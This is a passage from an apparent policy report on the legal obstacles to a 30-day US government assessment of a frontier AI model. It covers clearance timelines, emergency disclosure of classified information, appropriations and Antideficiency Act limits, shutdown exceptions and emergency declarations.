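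Mistakes on the form can use up much of the month. Investigators sent back 2.9 percent of cases between April and June 2026, and these took an average of 12.5 days to resolve, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, a group of the agencies that oversee vetting. AI researchers may have more to explain than most candidates, since many have foreign co-authors. Past drug use is another problem. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies tolerate almost none, while others overlook use from several years ago.

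### How long it takes now

DCSA's backlog fell from a peak of 725,000 cases in April 2018 to about 100,000 by January 2026, according to ClearanceJobs (2026), a recruitment site for people with clearances. It has since grown. The Performance Accountability Council's main report puts it at 121,000 for the spring quarter, while the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000. The higher figure appears to include about 27,000 follow-up checks on people who are already cleared, which would explain most of the gap.

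Official averages differ widely because they count different people and different stages.

| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, all DCSA cases, April to June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process across government, fastest 90 percent of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole process for defence contractors' staff, all cases, reported September 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

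According to ClearanceJobs, the source of the contractor figures, the investigation for a Top Secret clearance takes 97 days and the decision afterwards takes 126. Because the decision takes longer than the investigation, more investigators alone would not solve the problem.

The Institute for Law & AI estimated in 2025 that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented material takes at least six months and often a year or more. The official figures for Secret, roughly three to six and a half months, are consistent with this. The government-wide average for Top Secret is about five months, slightly below the Institute's minimum, but it leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, and the Institute's estimate includes the extra review that compartmented material requires.

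Older official figures understated how long clearances took. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), found that 86 percent of the timeliness figures it analysed from seven agencies were wrong, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that made clearances look faster than they were. Agencies say they have corrected the method, and the council now counts all cases instead of only the fastest 90 percent.

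Investigations seem to have become faster since then. The fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations took an average of 157 days in the summer of 2025 and 67 days in the spring of 2026. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that DCSA is also using AI for small decisions that a human then reviews. Average investigation times are still much longer than the hours mentioned in that title. If DCSA received a newcomer's complete form on day 8 of the example, an average Secret investigation would end on about day 65, and someone would still have to decide whether to grant the clearance.

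Agencies that work on cyber threats have the same problem. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

### People who already have a clearance

Officials could avoid the wait by choosing someone who already holds a clearance. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's clearance decisions, a practice called reciprocity. Under the *Checklist of Exceptions* that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2008, the second agency may not ask for a new form or review the old investigation unless an exception applies.

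Transferring a clearance within the Department of War takes up to two days. The Institute for Law & AI reports that people elsewhere can wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept an active clearance, partly because agencies interpret the standards differently. GAO found that the government has no reliable data on reciprocity, the acceptance of one agency's clearance by another, so nobody knows how common these delays are.

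CAISSI can avoid some of this by letting experts stay with their current employers. Specialists from the NSA or a national laboratory could see the threat data in their existing jobs and give CAISSI whatever conclusions they were able to declassify. Federally funded research centres could do the same. The Federation of American Scientists wants several of them, including MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess frontier models independently. These centres already have Defense Department contracts, technical staff and secure buildings, and because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on AI developers for money.

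### Interim and temporary access

A newcomer can often start work long before the investigation ends, because agencies first make a preliminary decision based on the form, fingerprints and quick database checks. In spring 2026 this decision took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk posts, which include those requiring a Secret clearance, and 24 days for high-risk posts. About 80 percent of people can start this way, although only about half of agencies supplied data. But permission to start work does not necessarily include access to classified information. An engineer with a preliminary decision could begin the unclassified tests and wait for the rest.

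An interim clearance allows access to classified information. According to ClearanceJobs' *What is an interim security clearance*, an interim Secret or Top Secret clearance can arrive 5 to 10 days after the authority receives a properly completed form. DCSA grants interim clearances to contractors' staff, and the sponsoring agency decides for its own appointees. If the form was complete on day 8, an engineer could have access between day 13 and day 18. That leaves about two weeks for classified work, which is probably enough to compare test results with threat data but not to design a new classified test.

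ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), the directive that now governs interim access, allows such access when it is in the national security interest. Executive Order 12968 permits it only in exceptional circumstances, limits it to the particular categories of information the work needs, and requires agencies to speed up the full investigation. The agency can withdraw the clearance at any time if investigators find something serious.

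In the example, Commerce would probably grant the interim clearance, but the NSA would own the data. The NSA could refuse to accept the clearance because interim clearances are one of the listed exceptions to reciprocity. The Institute for Law & AI also found that some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that the holders can do little useful work. Interim holders usually can't see compartmented material until they receive their full clearance.

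Officials can brief people outside government quickly when they want to. In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances to watch a classified video conference about who was attacking their websites. The executives watched from more than 40 FBI offices. But they needed only one briefing, and the attacks had already been going on for months. Sharing analysis with outside experts for a month would require more trust.

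One-time access is of little use here. It lets someone see material one level above their existing clearance, for example during a short project. According to USALearning, a government training site, it is open only to government personnel who are US citizens and already hold a Confidential or Secret clearance. It excludes compartmented information, and a person must wait 365 days before getting it again. A CAISI scientist with a Secret clearance could use it to read a Top Secret report, but a newcomer without a clearance could not. Executive Order 12968 also allows a cleared person to have higher access for up to 180 days for a need that is not expected to recur, which would cover the whole assessment.

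### Experts who are not US citizens

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance, and non-citizens earn 59 percent of new AI doctorates. If they made up the same share of staff at frontier developers, only about three of the eight newcomers would be eligible. The actual share may differ, because some graduates leave and others become citizens.

A non-citizen may get a Limited Access Authorization, which is not a clearance. ClearanceJobs (2018) describes it as a way to let someone with unique or unusual skills see specific classified information for a government contract. Under Executive Order 12968, the agency must have a compelling reason, and the person may see only what the government could release to their own country. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. A British engineer might qualify, but a Chinese engineer almost certainly would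 not, even after many years in California, because the United States shares almost no classified information with China.

When the person works for a contractor, the industrial security rules also bar these authorisations from covering Top Secret material and intelligence information, which would exclude most of the threat data in the example. The authorisation would be unlikely to arrive within the month anyway, because investigators must cover ten years of the person's life. The agency head may make exceptions to the order's conditions to further substantial national security interests, but for most non-citizens the realistic choice is unclassified work.

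### Emergency disclosure

The fastest exception requires no form, investigation or approval from another agency. In an emergency, section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head or designee disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it, when the disclosure is necessary to respond to an "imminent threat to life" or "in defense of the homeland". The exception also covers documents that another agency has marked as needing its consent before anyone shares them.

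The implementing rules require officials to disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. The government must keep custody of any documents in all but the most extraordinary cases, and each recipient should sign a nondisclosure agreement. Officials must report the disclosure to the agency that produced the information, within 72 hours if the emergency permits. The information stays classified, so a recipient may not repeat it.

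This probably would not cover an assessment made before any harm. On the Monday of the call, nobody has used the model in an attack, and the developer still controls it. A threat can be grave without being imminent, and the developer could hold the model back while officials studied it. The possibility that rivals are close to the same ability adds urgency, but officials would be doing the assessment partly to find out whether they are.

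Officials would have a better argument under "defense of the homeland". The order does not define the phrase, and only a threat to life has to be "imminent". Working out how to protect hospitals and power grids from a hacking tool that another company might soon release seems to fit the phrase. There must still be an emergency, and the disclosure must be necessary. Necessity would be hard to show if the NSA's own staff could do the comparison, or if the expert could get an interim clearance in ten days.

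The clause's history also supports a narrow reading. President George W. Bush added it in March 2003, when he amended the previous order on classification, *Executive Order 12958* (2003). The amended order's opening refers to defence against transnational terrorism. The obvious use for such a clause was to warn a police chief or a hospital of a coming attack without first checking for a clearance.

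A lawyer would therefore probably approve a specific warning but hesitate to approve a month of joint analysis. If the NSA learned that a foreign group was copying the model's weights from the developer's network, the agency could tell the company's uncleared security staff within the hour. It might also tell an outside expert one fact needed to stop the theft. Giving six experts a classified benchmark and asking for their views by day 30 would require a much broader reading of the clause.

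Courts would be unlikely to get involved, since the order gives private parties no right to sue. An official who misused the clause would worry more about an inspector general or losing their own clearance. Revealing communications intelligence to someone not authorized to receive it is also a crime. Officials would therefore want a signed decision from the agency head that named the recipients and the information.

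Officials can often take the simpler option of removing the secrets. Intelligence agencies regularly write versions of their reports that leave out how they obtained the information. The NSA might tell the experts that "some foreign groups can already do this, but slowly" without naming the groups or the source. The agency that classified the information would have to approve the wording, which might take a day or a week.

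### Secure rooms and computers

A cleared expert also needs an approved place to work with classified information. An engineer who joined CAISI could use the government's secure rooms, but a company that wanted to handle classified information in its own offices would need its own clearance. Employees of a company still seeking clearance get no access until the government has approved both the company and the individual, according to the copy of the industrial security rules on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. Investigators also check whether foreign owners could influence the company, which could be slow for an AI developer with large foreign investors.

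DCSA aims to complete the company checks within 14 days in 90 percent of cases and within 30 days in the rest. Fixing any problem it found with foreign ownership could take another 45 days on average. These are targets, and a company that DCSA cleared in 14 days would still need an approved room and approved computers.

Finding approved computers may be the hardest part of testing a frontier model with classified questions. Every machine that processes the questions must be approved to handle secrets, including the servers that run the model. The developer could copy the model's weights onto government machines, but it would be handing over its most valuable secret, and the government would need enough advanced chips to run the model. The developer could also use a commercial cloud service that is already approved for classified work. Setting up a new one takes far too long for an emergency.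 Microsoft spent 18 months preparing a version of GPT-4 that was cut off from the internet for American intelligence agencies, and it went live in 2024.

Testers could avoid this by keeping the model separate from the classified information. CAISI would use ordinary servers to run unclassified hacking tasks that resemble the classified ones, and cleared staff would then compare the scores with the threat data. The results would be less exact, because the substitute tasks may be easier or harder than exploiting the real flaws. But CAISI could start in the first week, and uncleared newcomers could take part in everything except the comparison.

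### Leaks and delay

The argument for full investigations is that one careless or disloyal person can do lasting damage. If someone published details of a secret test, developers could train their models to pass it. A foreign hacking group that saw the NSA's threat data would learn which of its methods the agency had detected. AI specialists are also attractive targets for foreign governments. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with companies in China.

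Developers have their own reasons to want careful vetting. Executive Order 14409 makes the government's early access to models subject to requirements on insider risk and confidentiality, among others. A company lending an unreleased model would have reason to worry if officials skipped background checks on the people testing it.

Yet full investigations have missed some of the people who did the most harm. Edward Snowden, who gave NSA documents to journalists in 2013, and Jack Teixeira, who posted military secrets in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, were both US citizens with Top Secret clearances. These cases do not show how many others investigations kept out. The quick checks behind an interim clearance would catch a criminal record or an obvious lie on the form, while the later interviews are more likely to reveal a hidden debt or relationship.

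Restricting what a newcomer sees would probably reduce the risk more than another two months of investigation. In the example, CAISSI could seek an interim Secret clearance for one engineer, show that person a few documents in a government room, and keep the other seven on unclassified work. A leak would then expose a few pages instead of a database. Whether this is enough depends on what officials need to decide. Classified information adds little to a judgment of whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, but it matters much more for estimating how far the model would improve what foreign hacking groups can already do.

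Some experts might also prefer not to see classified information because the nondisclosure agreement lasts for life. People who receive compartmented information must also usually submit related writing for government review before they publish it. A university researcher who worked with the NSA's data for three weeks could spend years checking whether new papers were too closely related to it.

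## Where would the money come from, and what happens in a shutdown?

The $5 million in the 30-day example is only 0.4 percent of what Congress gave NIST's main account for 2026. Even so, CAISSI probably couldn't get it from elsewhere in the Commerce Department before the assessment was due, because the department would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice. The most promising source is another agency, such as the NSA, that already has money for this kind of work. A shutdown would close most of CAISSI, although officials could probably keep a few people working on the emergency.

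### Three limits on federal money

The Constitution allows the government to draw money from the Treasury only under an appropriation, a law that provides money. Appropriations limit spending by purpose, period and amount.

- An agency may use the money only for the purpose Congress specified. NIST's main account pays for the institute's "necessary expenses". That is broad enough to cover testing an AI model, but not to help a hospital repair its software.
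- The agency must commit the money within a set period, usually one fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September.
- The agency may not commit more than the amount provided.

These limits apply when an agency "obligates" money, meaning it legally commits to pay. An official who signed a $5 million contract on day 3 for which no funds were available would break the law that day, even if payment was not due for months.

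The time limit on spending is least troublesome for NIST. *Public Law 119–74* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which funded the Commerce Department for fiscal year 2026, gave NIST's main account $1.249 billion "to remain available until expended", so leftover money stays usable after September. But Congress set aside about $405 million of that for projects its members had chosen, and NIST can't use it for anything else.

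### The Antideficiency Act and White House control

The Antideficiency Act bars officials from obligating more money than Congress has provided, or obligating money before Congress provides it. Violators face discipline, up to dismissal. A knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The agency must also report each violation to the President and Congress and name the person responsible. Prosecutors appear never to have used the criminal penalty, but few officials want to be named in such a report.

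The Act applies even when officials are in a hurry. In 2014, the Defense Department released five detainees from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier whom the Taliban had captured. An appropriations law barred the department from spending money on such transfers unless it notified Congress 30 days in advance. The department did not do so because officials thought the delay would endanger Bergdahl. GAO concluded that the department had violated the Antideficiency Act by spending at least $988,400 that was not legally available. The Commerce Department's 30-day rule has much the same wording.

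OMB also controls when agencies can use their money. It releases appropriations in portions, often by quarter or by project, mainly to stop agencies from running out before the year ends. This process is called apportionment. Exceeding a portion violates the Antideficiency Act, even if the agency has plenty left for the year. OMB can change a portion within a day or two, but it can also refuse or attach conditions.

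### Tracing the $5 million

The times below are rough estimates for a department that treats the request as urgent.

| Source | Who must act | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's own budget | The centre and NIST's budget office | None, for money OMB has released |
| Other Commerce Department money | The department, OMB, then notice to Congress | 30 days, plus about a week to prepare the notice |
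| Payment by another agency | Both agencies | One to four weeks |
| Gifts from companies | Commerce Department lawyers and officials | Days to weeks |
| A new appropriation | Congress and the President | Four days at the very fastest, usually months |

CAISI's $10 million comes out of at least $55 million that the explanatory statement to the 2026 law set aside for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ. Testing a dangerous model is within the money's purpose, so CAISI could start spending it on the first day of an emergency. But the same $10 million has to pay the staff all year.

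NIST could try to move money to CAISSI from its other work, which budget officials call reprogramming. Under the 2026 law, the department must notify the House and Senate Appropriations Committees 30 days before a reprogramming that starts a new activity, or that adds more than $500,000 or 5 percent to an existing one, whichever is less. For a centre with a $10 million budget, both limits are $500,000, so NIST could move a tenth of the money immediately. If the department sent notice of the rest on the Monday of the call, CAISSI could not spend it until day 31, the day after the assessment is due.

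The notice rule also covers leftover money from earlier years, so using that money doesn't avoid the wait. The rule has no emergency exception, although Congress wrote one into a nearby provision that allows certain transfers into the Secretary's office account in "extraordinary circumstances that threaten life or property".

A transfer moves money between accounts, for example from the Bureau of Industry and Security to NIST. The Commerce Department may transfer up to 5 percent of any of its appropriations, as long as no account grows by more than 10 percent. The bureau received $235 million for 2026, so the department could move up to $11.75 million from it. The amount is no obstacle, but a transfer needs the same 30 days' notice.

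Officials could avoid some of the delay. NIST's other AI researchers, who share the rest of the $55 million, could run some of the tests as part of their normal work. CAISI could also sign a $500,000 contract for a first round of tests, with an option to buy more after the notice period. Lawyers might object that the two stages were really one purchase, so the department would be wise to send the notice before signing anything.

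### Payment by another agency

The Economy Act of 1932 lets one federal agency order goods or services from another and pay for them. The NSA could use it to pay CAISI to assess the model. The ordering agency must have money available for the purpose and must decide that the order is in the government's best interest. It must also find that a private company could not do the work as conveniently or cheaply. The NSA should be able to show this easily, because CAISI already has testing agreements with developers.

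Both agencies would then sign an agreement setting out the work, the price and the accounts involved. The 30-day notice probably would not apply, because it covers money in the Commerce Department's own appropriations and the fees its agencies collect. The NSA would still have to follow the conditions on its own funds. The limits on the funds' purpose and period would also still apply at CAISSI, so the NSA could not use an order to extend the time available to spend expiring funds.

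This only works if the NSA has $5 million to spare. The Congressional Research Service points out that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear who will pay for the new tasks it gave agencies, such as a clearinghouse for information about AI-related security flaws. The Treasury Department, which leads the clearinghouse, did not specifically request 2027 funding for it. An agency that paid CAISSI would have to cut something else, and a senior official would probably need to decide which agency paid. Even so, $5 million is much easier to find in a defence budget than in NIST's.

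### Gifts and free computing

AI companies could easily afford the $5 million. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press article carried by ABC News. But an agency generally must send money it receives from outsiders to the Treasury, because keeping it would let the agency spend more than Congress had decided to give it.

Congress makes exceptions that let particular agencies accept gifts. The 2026 law, for example, does this for the heads of the Commission on Civil Rights and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A separate statute lets the Secretary of Commerce accept gifts of property to help the department's work. It is less clear whether free computing time from a company counts as property or as a service. A cooperative research agreement would be safer, because it lets federal laboratories accept staff, services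 and equipment from companies.

Deciding which company to accept help from is harder. People would have reason to doubt a favourable result if the model's developer had paid for the assessment, or an unfavourable one if a rival had. Few neutral companies have enough computing power to help, since the largest cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) either build frontier models or hold stakes in companies that do. The least troubling arrangement is for each developer to let CAISI test its model on the developer's own machines at no charge. Testers need access to the model anyway, and this could save a large part of the $5 million.

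### A new appropriation

Congress can move quickly after a disaster. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, and President Bush signed $10.5 billion in emergency funding on 2 September. On 24 February 2020 the White House asked for money to fight the coronavirus, and President Trump signed the bill on 6 March. Even an ordinary spending bill can pass in less than three weeks once the parties agree. The 2026 law that funds the Commerce Department was introduced on 6 January and became law on 23 January, according to Legilist's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). Negotiators had already spent months on its contents.

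Congress is unlikely to pass a separate bill for $5 million, particularly if officials can't explain the danger in public. It would be more realistic to add a sentence to a larger bill that Congress has to pass anyway.

### What a continuing resolution changes

When Congress has not finished its annual spending bills by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded at roughly last year's level. Fiscal year 2027 began under one that lasts until 11 December 2026. The Senate passed it 90 to 6 on 8 August and the House passed it 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The President signed it on 2 September.

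The stopgap (Congressional Record, 2026) continues last year's conditions along with last year's money, so the 30-day notice to Congress would still apply in the example. It also requires agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" needed to keep their work going, and bars them from starting any project or activity for which money was not available in 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* treats this ban as a standard part of such laws.

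The ban on new activities probably would not stop the assessment, because CAISSI tested AI models throughout 2026. GAO has also generally held that an activity is not new if the agency had the authority and money for it the year before, even if the agency did not carry it out. The ban would be more likely to stop a new classified testing laboratory or a new grant programme. Congress included several exceptions in the current stopgap, such as up to $2.85 billion for national security computer systems at the Defense Department and money to host a G7 financial summit, but none for NIST or CAISSI.

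The spending rate is a more serious obstacle. The stopgap covers 72 days, about a fifth of the year, so a centre with a $10 million annual budget would normally receive just under $2 million for the period. Most of that presumably goes on salaries. OMB can release money faster if an agency gives a good reason, but CAISI would then have little left for the spring. Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) describes a similar problem with grants, where agencies hold back awards until they know their full-year budget.

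CAISI's full-year budget for 2027 is undecided because Congress has not enacted the spending bill. In its report on the bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million for the centre, while cutting NIST's main account by about $249 million to $1 billion. The increase happens to match the cost of the assessment in the example, but the committee also wants the centre's money to cover a grant programme on AI chip security.

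Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that neither chamber had finished the 12 annual spending bills at the end of November. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. The White House reportedly suggested 31 March, and had already sent Congress a list of additions to the bill, such as money for missile defence and fighting wildfires. Some Democrats were under pressure to block a deal unless it restricted spending on the Iran war. If the Monday call came in the first days of December, officials would have an unusually good chance to get CAISSI's $5 million onto that list, but a few days after the deadline they might face a shutdown instead.

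### Who may work in a shutdown

When an agency's appropriation runs out and Congress doesn't replace it, the agency must suspend most of its work and send staff home without pay. Some people may continue, including:

- staff whose pay comes from money that has not run out, such as fees or leftover funds;
- staff whose work a law authorises to continue, either expressly or by clear implication;
- staff who help the President carry out constitutional duties, such as commanding the military;
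- staff who respond to emergencies "involving the safety of human life or the protection of property".

The Antideficiency Act bans unpaid work, with an exception for emergencies. Congress narrowed that exception in 1990, and the U.S. Code now excludes from it regular government functions "the suspension of which would not imminently threaten" life or property.

The Justice Department explained how to apply the exception in a 1995 opinion, which the White House budget office circulated to agencies as memorandum M-95-18. The work must have a reasonable connection to the safety of life or property, and delaying it must be reasonably likely to compromise that safety "in some significant degree". The department's 1981 test had said only "in some degree", and the lawyers added "significant" to discourage agencies from reading the test too loosely.

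CAISSI's routine testing would not pass this test, because finishing an ordinary evaluation a month late would put nobody in immediate danger. The Monday call is a much better case. If rivals are close to the same ability, one of them could release a model within weeks that lets criminals attack hospital computers, and the assessment would help officials decide whether to warn the hospitals. A sceptical lawyer could again object that no attack has happened. But the argument for an exception is stronger here than for showing secrets to uncleared experts, because the shutdown test also covers property and depends partly on what a delay would cause.

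The Commerce Department's lawyers could make this decision on the first day. The exception would cover only the staff and purchases the emergency required, so CAISI's other research would stop. Those staff would work without pay until the shutdown ended. The department could sign a contract for the emergency work but could not pay the contractor until Congress provided the money, and that delay might deter a small testing firm.

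The assessment also depends on people outside CAISSI, such as the OIRA officer who reviews the questions for developers. They can keep working during a shutdown if the emergency work could not go ahead without them, but someone has to make that case to each office. The Federal Register also publishes documents from unfunded agencies during a shutdown only if they relate to protecting life or property or to similar emergency functions. The Commerce Department would have to justify even an advisory committee meeting notice on these grounds.

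Congress can loosen these rules. In January 1996, during a long shutdown, it temporarily treated all federal employees as doing emergency work, according to the legislative notes on CustomsMobile.

A shutdown may also affect only some of the agencies involved. Two partial shutdowns occurred in the first half of 2026. The first began at the end of January, after Congress failed to pass six of the spending bills, and ended on 3 February. The second affected only the Department of Homeland Security and lasted from 14 February to 30 April. The Commerce Department already had its funding for the year, so neither shutdown affected CAISSI. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security, went about eleven weeks without a regular appropriation.

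### The autumn 2025 shutdown

The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 affected the Commerce Department. It lasted 43 days, until the President signed a law on 12 November that funded most agencies to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). If the Monday call had come on the first day of that shutdown, the 30-day assessment would have been due almost two weeks before the government reopened.

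Under its shutdown plan, the department would have sent home about four fifths of its staff. Little is publicly known about how many people at the centre kept working. NIST could have used any leftover money in its main account to keep some projects going, but whether this helped the centre would have depended on how much money was available and which projects NIST chose.

Security clearance investigations were better protected. DCSA charges other agencies for its investigations, so it can keep working during a shutdown with fees it has already collected. Its backlog was still low in January 2026, which suggests that the shutdown did no lasting damage. The agencies that decide whether to grant each clearance rely more on annual appropriations, so an investigator could finish a case while the staff who would decide it are furloughed.

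Paperwork reviews were more exposed to the shutdown because OMB's annual appropriation, which pays OIRA's staff, had also lapsed. An agency with an ordinary questionnaire could expect to wait until the government reopened. Emergency processing would have been possible in principle, but only if both the agency and OIRA counted the request as emergency work.

### Unpaid help

Some of the six experts in the example might offer to work for free, which would reduce the cost and avoid a hiring process, but the Antideficiency Act generally bans such "voluntary services." The ban dates from the nineteenth century, when agencies let clerks work unpaid overtime and the clerks later asked Congress for the money.

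The most useful exception to the ban dates from 1913, when the Attorney General concluded that it did not cover people who agree in advance to work for free and give up any claim to payment. Each expert could therefore sign a short waiver before starting, which would take minutes. A waiver does not work for a job whose pay is fixed by statute, which normally includes the engineer's temporary appointment.

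Congress has also authorised unpaid work by consultants, student volunteers and some other groups. The emergency exception lets officials accept help without a waiver, for example from volunteers in a flood, but the same "imminent" limit applies as in a shutdown. None of these exceptions removes a conflict of interest, because the ethics laws also cover unpaid consultants who hold an appointment.

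### Why Congress guards these limits

Control over money is Congress's strongest means of restraining a President. Congress passed the Antideficiency Act because agencies were spending their annual budgets in a few months and then asking for more, which forced Congress to either provide it or let public services stop. The notice rules let members of Congress object before an agency takes money from work they chose to fund. In the example, they might object if the $5 million came from NIST's database of software flaws, which many companies rely on for their own security.

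A loosely controlled emergency fund would also pose a risk particular to CAISSI, because an administration that disliked an AI company could use the money to investigate it or to produce findings that justified restricting its models. The ban on outside money reduces the opposite risk, that the centre will come to depend on the companies it tests.

A 30-day wait still seems too long for $5 million. Without it, the Appropriations Committees could learn of the spending the same day, question officials about it within the week and cut the department's budget the following year if the answers were poor. They would lose the chance to block the money before it was spent, but that matters much more for a $500 million programme than for a month of testing. The strongest reason to keep the wait is that agencies would probably overuse an exception, as the Environmental Protection Agency did when it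 sought emergency approval for paperwork it had allowed to expire.

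## Does declaring an emergency lift these rules?

Declaring a national emergency would not suspend any of the five rules. It only activates powers that other statutes name, and none of those powers appears to apply to the rules. Three narrower declarations can help. One lets the Health Secretary skip the PRA, and the other two open emergency funds. The Defense Production Act needs no declared emergency for most purposes. Its power to compel answers from companies is best suited to an assessment made before any harm occurs, but that power expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

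### What a national emergency switches on

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found four emergency declarations still in force, one from the Korean War. Together they kept about 470 special provisions of law available to the President. The Act does not define an emergency. The President signs a declaration, sends it to Congress, publishes it in the Federal Register and names the statutes that the government will use. This can all happen within a few days. The emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it.

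Each named statute then grants only the powers written into it. The March 2020 declaration on COVID-19 let the Health Secretary relax Medicare's rules for hospitals. A 2019 declaration about the southern border let the Defense Department redirect $3.6 billion of military construction money to a wall. Neither changed how agencies question companies or consult experts.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, has counted well over 100 powers that an emergency declaration can make available. None seems to suspend the PRA, FACA or the conflict-of-interest laws. The President can change most of the clearance rules without declaring an emergency. A declaration might help justify using the Antideficiency Act's emergency exception, but it would not settle whether the exception applies.

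The emergency power that comes closest to lifting these rules is Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law on contracts. It lets certain agencies, including the Commerce Department, sign contracts without following many of the usual rules if this would help national defence, but only during a national emergency. In the example, it might save CAISI some days in hiring a testing firm, but the centre would still need the money.

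The United States already has a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. President Obama declared it in April 2015 so that the government could freeze hackers' assets, and his successors have renewed it. Dozens of others are in force, the oldest from the 1979 Iran hostage crisis. This is a good reason not to tie exceptions to the National Emergencies Act. If Congress had suspended FACA "during a national emergency", it would have been suspended continuously since 1979.

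### Narrower declarations

Three other declarations have their own triggers and deciders.

| Declaration | Who decides | Trigger | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency | Secretary of Health and Human Services | A disease or disorder presents an emergency, or one otherwise exists, such as a bioterrorist attack | A fund that Congress has left almost empty; the PRA waiver has a similar but wider trigger |
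| Stafford Act emergency | The President, usually at a governor's request | States need federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe | Up to $5 million, or more if the President finds a continuing and immediate risk |
| Significant cyber incident | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the National Cyber Director | A serious incident has occurred or is likely to occur imminently, and other resources are probably insufficient | A fund for which Congress provided $100 million |

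**Public health.** Of these powers, only the one created by the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lifts one of the five rules outright. Health officials had complained that PRA reviews delayed studies in earlier outbreaks, such as the 2009 flu pandemic. The Secretary may now waive the PRA for voluntary questions during a public health emergency, or when a disease or disorder is "significantly likely" to become one. The waiver takes effect the day the Secretary posts a short justification on the department's website. Once it ends, continuing projects have 30 days to comply with the PRA.

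During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department applied the waiver to particular voluntary projects rather than to all its agencies' requests for information. The waiver covers only the department's agencies. The Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had to get emergency processing from OMB before it could start surveying households about the pandemic in April 2020. CAISI is also part of Commerce and would be in the same position.

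An AI system's biological abilities would trigger the waiver only in some circumstances. Suppose testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The statute concerns diseases, and nobody would have made one yet. A lawyer would struggle to call an outbreak "significantly likely" based on a test result. The waiver might apply if intelligence agencies learned that a group was using the model to grow a pathogen. The health department could then send all 12 developers the same questions on the day it posted the waiver. The Commerce Department could not use the waiver by having the health department send Commerce's questionnaire, because Commerce would still be the sponsor.

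A model that is good at hacking would fit even less well. When a ransomware attack on the payment company Change Healthcare disrupted hospitals and pharmacies across the country in February 2024, the department did not declare a public health emergency. A declaration would also bring little money. The public health emergency fund held about $57,000 when the government declared the opioid crisis an emergency in 2017.

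**Disasters.** The Stafford Act of 1988 governs federal help after hurricanes, floods and other disasters. Its definition of an emergency covers situations that need federal help "to lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe", and Presidents often declare emergencies before a hurricane reaches land. The President can act without a governor's request if the federal government has the main responsibility for the problem, as President Trump did for COVID-19 in March 2020.

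The ordinary limit is $5 million per emergency, the same amount officials want in the example. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can direct other agencies to do work and reimburse them for it, so it could in principle pay CAISSI within days. The Act also lets agencies hire temporary staff for disaster work without the usual competition, although conflict-of-interest laws still apply to them. The current stopgap law, as printed in the Congressional Record, lets FEMA draw on its disaster fund as fast as its response work requires, while NIST must make its money last.

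Stafford Act money is meant to support state and local efforts. Protecting hospitals from a hacking campaign would count, but testing an unreleased model in a federal laboratory is further from the Act's purpose. To use the money for such tests, a President would have to explain which catastrophe they would help avert.

Congress created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund in the 2021 infrastructure law and gave it $20 million a year for five years. The money can be used until September 2028 to help victims and for technical work such as analysing malware and looking for vulnerabilities. The Secretary of Homeland Security must personally declare a cyber incident, and the declaration lasts up to 120 days unless the Secretary renews it.

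The fund can be used only for an "incident", which means an event that puts, or is about to put, computer systems or their data at risk without lawful authority. A developer that tests its own model on practice targets has not caused one. If a foreign group stole the model's weights and began probing American networks, the Secretary could declare an incident that day. The Secretary would have to publish the declaration within 72 hours, and the attackers would then learn that the government had noticed them.

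### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, when the government needed factories to supply the Korean War. It has since widened the act's definition of national defence, which now includes homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Protecting power grids from an AI model that could attack them plausibly falls within that definition.

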